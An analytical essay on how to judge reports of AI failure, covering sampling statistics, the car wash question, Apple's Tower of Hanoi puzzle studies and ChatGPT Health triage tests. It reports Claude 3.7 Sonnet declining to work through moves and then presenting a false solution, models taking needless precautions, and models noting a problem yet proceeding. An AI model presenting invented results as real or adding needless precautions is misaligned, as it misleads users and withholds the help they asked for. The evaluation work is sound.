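GPT-5 failed in three of ten runs. If a chatbot's true failure rate is 30% and 20 people each ask it the question once, independently, the chance that all 20 get a correct answer is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. So there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them can post a screenshot of a failure. If thousands of people tried, such a screenshot would be almost guaranteed even at much lower failure rates.

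Someone who replies with ten successes in a row has ruled out only failure rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model that fails 26% of the time would get through ten independent runs without a mistake about 5% of the time, since 0.74 to the tenth power is roughly 0.05. Twenty straight successes lower the limit to 14%, and a hundred lower it to 3%. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a tester would need 299 successes and no failures.

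Wunderlich calls the five models with perfect scores reliable, but each could still fail one time in five. The models that scored zero out of ten could also succeed occasionally. GLM-4.7 was wrong on its single run, then right in six out of ten runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but they may not be. In the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a commenter warns about setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. The model may then return the same wrong answer every time, even if it would usually find the right one by generating several answers and ranking them. Repeating that run a hundred times would add very little information about the model's ability, though the repeated error would matter a great deal to a user with the same setting.

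### Missing information and revealed answers

People who called the car wash question unclear were making a claim that somebody could test. If missing information caused the failures, supplying it should fix them. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo changed the distance to 100 meters and ran six versions of the prompt 20 times each:

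| What Jo added to the question | "Drive" out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An expert role | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and car | 6 |
| The role and a reasoning structure | 17 |
| The role, the structure and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

Sonnet was told that the car was parked in the driveway and its owner was at home. That removes any reasonable doubt about where the car was, yet Sonnet still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. So lack of clarity was at most a small part of the problem. The complaint about bad prompting is a little stronger for another wording that circulated. In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks asked nine AI systems a version that began "My car is dirty" and never said that the owner wanted to wash it. Roughly half failed.

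Jo's reasoning structure, which came from job interview advice, made the model write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures. The structure did not mention cars or distances, and a user could have written it without knowing the answer, so the successes are fair evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could work the answer out.

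The same model, Sonnet 4.5, had scored zero out of ten in Wunderlich's test. He wrote that the correct answer "isn't accessible to" the models in that group. He was wrong about Sonnet 4.5. By Gwern's principle, its ten failures with one prompt had shown only that this prompt didn't work.

After a failure, Jo also asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" Sonnet then corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs that had started with the bare question. But this follow-up points to the mistake, and only someone who had already noticed the mistake would ask it. Jo admits that it is leading and suggests "Are you sure?" as a neutral alternative.

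Adding a starting date that the tenant had left out would supply missing information, whereas a prompt gives away the answer when it carries out the step that the question was meant to test. The multiple-choice juice prompt is harder to classify. It made clear that the question was about safety, which the original story had left vague, but it also cut the possible answers to two. Using bleach in the same prompt would be one way to test how much it gave away. If GPT-3 then chose "dangerous", the prompt had helped it apply information it had learned. If it chose "safe" again, the prompt had only made that answer more likely.

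Alexander's rewordings had a similar problem. In one of Marcus's old prompts, someone had left their keys in a pub and gone home, and the prompt ended with "My keys are now". Alexander reasonably pointed out that "now" suggests that the keys have moved. His first rewording asked for a continuation about where the keys would be the next morning and got "gone". His second was a plain question and got the right answer. The second was clearer, but he stopped rewording once a version worked.

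A prompt that works in a test may also stop working in a product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of the interview structure on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Used alone, the structure produced the right answer in all 100 runs. Inside a longer prompt like those used in real products, it succeeded in none of 20 runs with one version of that prompt and six of 20 with the other. A defender who says "just use the right prompt" would need to show that the prompt still works in the product.

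### Changing the question

A researcher can also keep the wording fixed and change a detail that should make no difference. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this with older models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They told the models that "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They ran four versions with different small numbers for N and M, each at least 30 times with each of three kinds of prompt.

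GPT-4 was almost never right on one version of the question and almost always right on another, whether the prompt asked for a normal response, careful thought or just the answer. The wording doesn't explain the failures, because the version that GPT-4 got right had the same wording.

The researchers also checked whether the models had trouble with a simpler part of the task. They kept the opening sentence and asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question, M + 1. Models solved these without the large swings. The swings also appeared in a version about friends, with an extra sentence to remove any ambiguity, which counts against the objection that Alice's brother could be a half-brother with other sisters.

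The results also pose a problem for the sampling principle. Someone who happened to choose the easy version would have found a prompt that worked nearly every time and might have concluded that the model had the ability. But a success shows that a model can solve that problem with those numbers, not necessarily that it can solve other problems of that kind.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, applied similar reasoning to the car wash. A model might answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to answer "drive" whenever the choice is between walking and driving. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card can separate the two explanations, because a model that takes the purpose into account should answer "walk".

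They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions like this. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp makes the object light enough to carry. Human raters agreed on the right action for each question before any model was tested on it. Raters chose the action that allowed for the hidden obstacle 96.5% of the time when the obstacle was present and 9.8% of the time when it was absent. The researchers also used these ratings to decide which questions to keep, so the figures probably overstate human accuracy somewhat.

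Li and colleagues ran the July 2026 versions of ten models seven times on each question. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on essentially every question with an obstacle, but took the needless precaution in 18% of runs without one. The other models did so in 12% to 39% of runs. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than the raters on the gap between the two rates, and only slightly. A test of only car-wash-style traps would have missed these needless precautions.

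It would also have made some prompting advice look better than it was. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal raised its score by nine points on an earlier, less carefully matched set of questions. On the matched pairs, the same advice made the model slightly worse, because it took more needless precautions. Only one of the 12 planned comparisons of prompts and models showed a clear but small improvement.

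The original kind of mistake also persisted. On questions where an object had to be at the destination, the ten models together were right 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more on other kinds of obstacle. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model answered "drive" in 46% of runs. Marina Danilevsky of IBM says the viral question no longer works because models have learned it. A correct answer to it is now weak evidence, so the tire question is a better test.

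Some recorded failures are grading errors. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", counted any response containing both as ambiguous, and gave every version of the prompt a score of zero. When Li and colleagues told an AI grader about the hidden obstacle, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the obstacle was absent. The grader made no mistakes on 480 responses when they gave it only the question and the correct answer.

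In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 traps like the car wash question. Each was a request for a plan or calculation that could not work, such as refueling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and declining to go ahead in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the models did so less than 30% of the time. But Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model failed and rewrote the ones it handled too easily, and they say the scores don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

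They also separated two kinds of failure that a single score would combine. In 31.1% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 did the whole task without mentioning the problem. In another 13.5%, it mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway, which the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did in 44% of cases. When a model mentions the problem, a user who reads the whole response at least gets a warning, but an automated system that acts on the plan might not.

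Some models went along with a request despite recognizing the problem. When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading task and asked these models again about the relevant fact, the models could often supply it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure is one of elicitation, "not competence". That is convincing if competence means knowing that a battery-electric car doesn't take petrol. But the original requests also tested whether the model would apply the fact without a reminder, which a direct question about the fact doesn't test.

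## Apple's puzzle experiments and the charge of an unfair test

A prompt that states every rule of a well-known puzzle is hard to blame for a wrong answer. In June 2025, researchers at Apple published results from four such puzzles. The models did so badly on the larger versions that some readers took the results as a judgment on the whole technology. Defenders of the models blamed the test instead. They were partly right, but their best-known reply also contained mistakes.

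### Four puzzles that can grow

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Scores on mathematics benchmarks are hard to interpret because a model may have seen the problems in training, so the team chose puzzles they could make bigger without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a one-row board by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

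The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without the long working, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each size of each puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could produce up to 64,000 tokens (words and word fragments) per attempt. A program then played through each list of moves, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Past a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. More surprisingly, the reasoning models began to write less working near that size, even though they were mostly well below their output limit. The models also still failed at roughly the same size when the team put a method for solving the puzzle into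 the prompt.

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity. Gary Marcus, whose GPT-3 questions had drawn the earlier complaints about prompting, went further. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he wrote that nobody was going to "solve physics" with systems that "can't play Tower of Hanoi on a tower of 8 discs".

### Did the answers fit?

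AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the harder puzzles needed more reasoning than the models had room for. Zvi quotes him in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* as adding that a person with a few hours would fail too. If the models failed only because they ran out of space, their scores would show very little about whether they could reason.

This objection can be checked with arithmetic. The shortest solution with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles it. In Apple's format, a move is three numbers in brackets, for the disk and the two pegs. At 5 to 10 tokens a move, the list alone would need:

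| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 per move | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 |
| 14 | 16,383 | 81,915 | 163,830 |

The full list of moves exceeds the 64,000-token budget at 13 disks if a move takes 10 tokens, and at 14 disks if it takes 5, so zero scores at those sizes were inevitable. But the reasoning models had begun to fail at 7 or 8 disks. To exceed the budget at 8, a model would have to spend about 250 tokens on every move. Apple's instructions told models to include complete lists of moves in their working, but even writing the 8-disk list three times would use only about an eighth of the budget. The objection is more plausible at 10 disks, where the budget allows about 63 tokens a move and careful checking could use them all.

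In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that the first bad move usually came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with 10. An error at move 40 was not caused by the model reaching its output limit.

The model may have failed because it stopped working through the moves. Lawrence Chan of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated part of the experiment. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025) reports that with 9 or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced an incorrect list of moves without working it out. This is a simple explanation for the shrinking effort. It is also consistent with Apple's point about early mistakes, since a list produced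 this way is likely to go wrong early.

Chan calls the behavior "evidence of good judgment". That description fits the newer Claude Opus 4, which regularly refused to attempt the list when he tried it in the chatbot app, but it's too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained why it wouldn't do the work and then gave a false solution. Chan's explanation also starts at 9 disks, so it doesn't account for the trouble at 8.

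Apple's accuracy score gave zero to a list cut off by the token limit, a list made up after the model gave up, and a real attempt with one mistake. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) first recorded how each response ended, and only afterwards was it judged correct or incorrect. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 5 of 300 responses by DeepSeek models to mathematics problems hit the limit without giving a final answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, none did, and of those five, three were correct and two were wrong. Raising the limit and counting how many failures disappear is a direct way to test a complaint about output length.

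### The rebuttal that began as a joke

In the most widely shared defense of the models, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Opus and Lawsen (2025) raised the output-length objection but got the arithmetic wrong. They argued that the Hanoi puzzles exceeded the token limits at just the sizes where the models failed. "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and Alex Lawsen worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy.

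The comment's calculation assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again at every move, so the total grew with the square of the number of moves. For 8 disks this gives about 325,000 tokens, but Apple had asked for only one list, which takes 1,275. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its samples with a budget of 64,000 tokens, which would have been impossible if the formula were right. The formula also doesn't produce the limits given in the comment. It puts 7 disks at about 80,600 tokens, so Claude's limit should have been 6 disks, not the "7–8" that matched the reported collapse. Chan also found other errors, including an unsupported statement about how hard Blocks World is for a computer.

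Lawsen later revised the comment, admitting the mistake, allowing 10 tokens a move and putting the limit at 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen also conceded that the collapse came before that limit, which gives up most of the original argument about the Tower of Hanoi.

By then Lawsen had explained that the comment was a joke. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that he was surprised by how many people took it seriously, which he called "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025) reproduces a passage in which Lawsen says a researcher in the field told him the satire had failed because conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality. Shin (2025) had to correct an account of a machine learning journal club that had discussed the comment as genuine research from Anthropic. Shin thought the comment had fooled people because some of its complaints about Apple's methods were legitimate.

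Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, stressed that the comment was a joke and concluded that the Apple paper "still looks to be basically correct". He had a point against people who were citing the comment as a refutation. But the comment, though a joke, contained a sound objection that Apple could not dismiss.

### Puzzles with no solution

Some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs of actors and agents, and three people when there were more. A three-person boat is enough for at most five pairs, so no list of moves could pass on the puzzles with six or more.

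This defect is worse than an error in an answer key, because no correct list existed. A model that offered a solution to one of these puzzles was wrong, but a model that correctly reported that no solution existed would also have scored zero. Opus and Lawsen wrote that models were losing marks this way, though they gave no example of a model recognizing that the puzzle was impossible.

Shojaee and colleagues responded by limiting the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They explained that its "dynamics shift considerably" at six, which understates the problem, since the puzzle can't be solved at that size. Their main reply was better, because it pointed out that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings. The failures persisted after the team removed the unsolvable puzzles, so those puzzles can't explain the collapse.

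Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when the prompt used one of its common names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Under the familiar names, Claude sometimes gave the right final answer after failing to find one in its working, which suggests that it remembered a published solution. Apple's unfamiliar version was therefore probably the better test of reasoning, even though it produced more failures, which a defender could blame on bad wording.

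In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at CSIC, Spain's national research council, repeated the test with only solvable puzzles and a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version ten times. Gemini had little trouble with the two-seat boat puzzles, which are solvable for at most three pairs. Apple's scores for the models it tested stand, but failure at three pairs is evidently not common to all reasoning models.

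Gemini also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues describe this as a highly complex task that would challenge people, but a model can solve it by repeating one simple pattern. Two pairs row over and one pair rows back, and no actor is ever separated from their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, close to the 200 moves the researchers mention.

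Gemini did worst with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where it also used the most tokens. These are the largest puzzles solvable with that boat, and very few sequences of moves solve them. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a graph of accuracy against size can mislead readers about which puzzles are hard for a model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues made their own mistake in explaining the difficulty at five pairs. They said that larger groups in a three-seat boat have more solutions, but by the rule they had given earlier, such groups have none.

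### A program instead of a list

Opus and Lawsen also tried asking the models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and two other models did this with "very high accuracy" and in under 5,000 tokens, although Opus and Lawsen admit that they ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Writing a program may not be the same task as listing the moves. Apple made the puzzle bigger to find out when models would start to fail, but size hardly matters when the model only has to write a program, because the program for 15 disks is the same as the one for 3, apart from one number. The standard program is also only a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model could recall it without working anything out.

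The programs show that the models knew how to solve the puzzle, but not that they could follow the method for hundreds of moves. Apple's own experiment had already suggested that they couldn't, because giving them the method didn't help. As Chan puts it, the models already knew the algorithm and had trouble carrying it out.

Apple's version of that experiment for Checker Jumping is less convincing. Shojaee and colleagues say that the models only had to execute prescribed steps. But the method in the prompt was a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up if it leads nowhere. The number of steps in such a search grows much faster than the number of moves in the solution, so following it by hand would have taken far more work than carrying out a fixed list of steps.

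The revised paper also defends not letting models run code. Its authors compare the models to a student who complains about doing integration by hand in an exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. That justifies the test but also limits what it can show. Chan says that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and would write a script instead, and nobody would conclude from this that he can't reason. Marcus answers that people fail because their memory is limited, and that machines with gigabytes of memory shouldn't have that excuse. But plenty of storage doesn't ensure that a model will track the disks correctly as it writes. Neither Chan nor Greenblatt reported testing people on the same puzzles, so their comparison with human performance is a plausible guess.

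The program is the better answer for someone who just wants the disks moved, and a chatbot that can run code could also produce the list of moves. Many long jobs have no such shortcut. An assistant comparing dozens of flights has to check times, baggage rules and reviews for each one, and an early mistake may spoil the final choice.

### Longer runs

A very small error rate per move can produce what looks like a sudden collapse as disks are added. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it will complete the 31 moves for 5 disks in 73% of attempts. It will complete the 255 moves for 8 disks in only 8% of attempts, and the 1,023 moves for 10 disks in about 0.003%. At 99.9% per move, it would still solve the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time.

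Apple considered this explanation and tested DeepSeek-R1 with the temperature set to zero. R1 still collapsed at 8 disks, but a model can pick a wrong move without any randomness. Apple also found that Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which is harder to explain with a constant error rate. Chan observed that Claude stopped doing the work on large puzzles, which could explain this result.

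Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the need for planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each of many common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models they compared got the first step right almost every time. But without writing out its reasoning, even the best model had fewer than half of its runs still correct by the 15th step. The error rate also rose as the runs went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier answers, the models made more mistakes afterward, though models that wrote out their reasoning were largely unaffected.

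With their reasoning switched on, models could also do many more steps in a single response. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested had a correct plan too, because they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. Adding numbers is easier than tracking disks, so GPT-5's result doesn't show that it could have solved an 11-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 2,047 moves. But it does show that a reasoning model can complete a run of that length.

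If the problem is the length of each response, breaking the job into pieces should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often moving disks back and forth legally but uselessly. The researchers concluded that the puzzle's complexity caused the failures, not the length of the output. Output length can't be the whole explanation, but 8 disks still take 255 correct moves in a row, however many requests they are spread over, and nothing in the procedure caught a mistake before the next request built on it.

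Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, added that missing check. Their system requested one move at a time, repeating each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It discarded responses with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error, and relatively small models without long reasoning were enough.

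The voting works because the model's mistakes are rarely the same. In the worst case for a vote, all its errors are the same wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues show that the right move then wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where p is the model's accuracy and k is the required lead in votes. If the model is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting through all 20 disks without an error is about 34% with a required lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four.

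This approach also changes the task, because the researchers decided what counted as a step and ordinary software passed each position to the next request. The result is good evidence about what a company could build from unreliable models, but weaker evidence about what a model can do in one response. Progress on single responses has been less complete. *LEAD* (March 2026) reports that accuracy still falls rapidly on tasks with long sequences of simple steps. Based on tests with the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, it concludes that models can stay on course in long tasks only if the tasks are broken up for them.

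Most of the wrong answers in Apple's experiments remain wrong, whatever caused them. The exceptions are the Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose solutions could not fit in the token budget and the impossible river crossings, where a model might have scored zero for correctly refusing to give a solution. The claim that the models were unreliable held up best. Anyone who asked them for a few hundred dependent moves in one response, with nothing to check the moves, would usually have received an incorrect list. Nobody argued that a model's maker should be held responsible for a failed puzzle.

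As evidence that the models lacked a capability, Apple's results show only that they could not reliably carry out long procedures unaided, at least with the prompts Apple tried. The results do not establish that the models could not reason, because slips in execution and giving up explain much of the collapse at least as well. Even Marcus's remark about eight disks was slightly too strong, since DeepSeek-R1 had solved that puzzle in nearly one attempt in five.

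## ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, a team at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing whether it would send people with medical emergencies to hospital. In February, they reported that it had failed to do so in 52% of emergency cases. OpenAI replied that the test was unrealistic, and a group of Australian researchers tried to find out how much of the result came from the test's format. As with Apple's puzzles, the defense was that the test was unfair, but here wrong answers could kill, and doctors also disagreed about which answers were right.

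### What the 52% counts

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and blood pressure. They made 16 variants of each version, changing the patient's race and sex. Some variants also added an obstacle to getting care or a misleading remark, such as a friend saying the symptoms weren't serious. ChatGPT Health answered each of the 960 resulting messages once, in a new conversation.

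In every message, the researchers asked ChatGPT Health for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. Doctors call this kind of decision triage, and under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. Three doctors on the research team had used clinical guidelines to choose the right letter for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring letters.

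Only four vignettes had D as the single right answer, and they described just two patients. One was having an asthma attack. The other had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Sixteen variants of four vignettes make 64 responses, and ChatGPT Health answered C in 33 of them, or 51.6%. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows where the 33 came from:

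| Patient | Information in the message | Answered C instead of D |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

A single asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Most of the differences between variants should not have changed the advice, so the 16 variants are closer to 16 repeats of one question than to 16 patients. They are good evidence of how ChatGPT Health handled this patient, but weak evidence about emergencies in general.

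The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. But 17% is no better an estimate of the rate for all emergencies, because it depends just as much on which ones the researchers included.

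Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It didn't mention that these cases came from two patients.

The wrong answers are more worrying than the percentage. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the fuller version, a test also showed slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which can mean breathing is starting to fail. One ChatGPT Health response called this "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but still chose C on the grounds that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". Some models had similarly mentioned the problem in the car wash traps and gone ahead anyway.

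### What the reviewers objected to

The journal published the anonymous reviews and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer expected real users to write longer, less organized messages, and thought people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another said the prompts didn't resemble what a patient would write, and that requiring the chatbot to answer with a letter might hide the more careful advice it would give in its own words. This reviewer also worried that the study's main claim depended on only four emergency vignettes.

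Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this reviewer's suggestion to call the study a stress test. That is a good answer to the complaint that emergencies are rare, since even a rare miss can be fatal. But a stress test is used to find conditions under which a system fails. It can't show how often the system fails in ordinary use, so the label fits poorly with a headline percentage.

They also argued that real messages would probably produce worse results, because their case descriptions were clear and complete. This is plausible, but their emergency results give it little support. ChatGPT Health missed 56% of emergencies when the message included test results and 47% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. All five ketoacidosis misses came when the message included the laboratory results that confirmed the condition. Some of the explanations described the patient's normal potassium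 and kidney results as reassuring. The extra information may have given ChatGPT Health more grounds for reassurance.

The researchers defended the letter answers as reproducible and easy to score, but acknowledged in the article that open-ended answers might have contained more hedging. They hadn't tried any other prompt. In a final comment, the second reviewer said that ChatGPT Health looked better once the textbook emergencies were counted, and that it hadn't been stress-tested 960 times if the variants barely affected its answers.

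OpenAI made a similar objection in public. In the NPR report *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Riddle (2026) quotes the company's view that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT. In another news report, *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single response to a scenario. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

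The point about conversation is fair, because the prompt told ChatGPT Health to pick a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. That is a reason to run a different test, but it doesn't show that the product would pass one. Limited access reduces the number of people who might get bad advice but doesn't change how often the advice is bad. The limited access does cast doubt on the press release's claim that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. Riddle gives that figure for health questions to ChatGPT as a whole.

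The complaint about letters applies much less to another of the study's findings. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT Health to show a banner with a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 vignettes involving such thoughts, in 16 variants each, and the banner never appeared for ten of them. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal test results. The banner is separate from the lettered answer, so the choice of letters is unlikely to explain the missing banners, though the unusual prompt may have had some effect.

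These results are good evidence that the banner was unreliable. The researchers also called it "inverted", meaning it appeared more readily for patients at lower risk. That claim is weaker because it depends mostly on one patient, who had no specific plan and got the banner in 23 of 32 responses. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers reported "no systematic relationship" between the banner and the severity of the case.

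### The same cases in different formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection about letters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They work in Australia, where ChatGPT Health wasn't available, so they used other models through their APIs. Their results can show how much the format affects models' answers in general, but not what ChatGPT Health would have answered in a different format.

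They started with 17 cases of their own, including an asthma attack. Five models each answered the asthma question 25 times with a letter and 25 times in their own words. When choosing a letter, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency room 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

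Across the 17 cases, average accuracy rose from 64% to 70% when the models received ordinary messages without the exam-style instructions. In an early version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that format, "not model capability", drove the failures, and that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They withdrew the stronger claim after testing the original vignettes, and the title now includes "not only". Their own cases had been a poor substitute for those vignettes because an AI model had helped write them, and because the patient with ketoacidosis, who had gone three days without insulin, was much sicker than the one in the Mount Sinai study. The ordinary messages also differed from the exam-style prompts in several ways.

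The new test used the simplest variant of each of the 60 original vignettes, in which the patient was a white man and there was no misleading remark or obstacle to care. The team used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice that kept every fact. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or made the case sound more or less urgent. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered with a letter or in free text, and two AI graders converted the free text into letters.

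| Wording | Answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The answer format made only a small difference across all 60 vignettes but a large one on the four emergencies. The models missed fewer emergencies when they had to choose a letter, the opposite of what happened in the earlier asthma experiment. A defender therefore can't assume that requiring a letter makes a model look worse than it is.

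The first row of the table also suggests that the format doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. The six models were given the same prompt as ChatGPT Health, and when it included the asthma patient's test results, they chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health had answered C to that message and to most of its variants. It ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, and seems to have handled this patient worse than the others.

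Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the fair comparison for the 16.7% is with ChatGPT Health's own answers to the four plain variants, of which it missed one, or 25%. That compares like with like, but it makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because when the message gave only the asthma patient's symptoms, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room for only one of 16 variants, which happened to be the plain one.

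Using only plain variants also hid a weakness the critics had found themselves. In an earlier check, they had given two models all 16 variants of the symptoms-only emergencies in the original format. GPT-5.2 always chose the emergency room, although it missed the critics' own asthma case in 21 of 25 letter answers. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency room in all eight variants without a misleading remark, but in only one of the eight with such a remark. Both sets used the same answer format, so the drop is a problem with the model's reliability.

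### When "today" counts as a miss

The free-text answers to the emergency vignettes were less alarming than a 50% miss rate suggests. None told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks. The usual advice to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. The usual advice to the asthma patient was to go to an urgent care clinic or an emergency room within hours.

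The scale had no letter for "today". The AI graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice on what the patient should do if things changed. So they often gave answers a C, which officially means within 24–48 hours, and those answers counted as misses.

This seems too harsh for the advice on ketoacidosis. A patient who followed it would go to the emergency room if they had no meter or got a high reading. Only a patient with good readings would go elsewhere, and they would still see a doctor the same day. The asthma advice is harder to defend if the patient needed a hospital, because it allowed a clinic instead.

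The two graders also disagreed with each other. When the models answered the original wording in free text, one grader counted 11 of the 24 emergency answers as misses and the other counted 6. The gap was widest for ketoacidosis without test results, where one grader failed five of the six answers and the other failed one.

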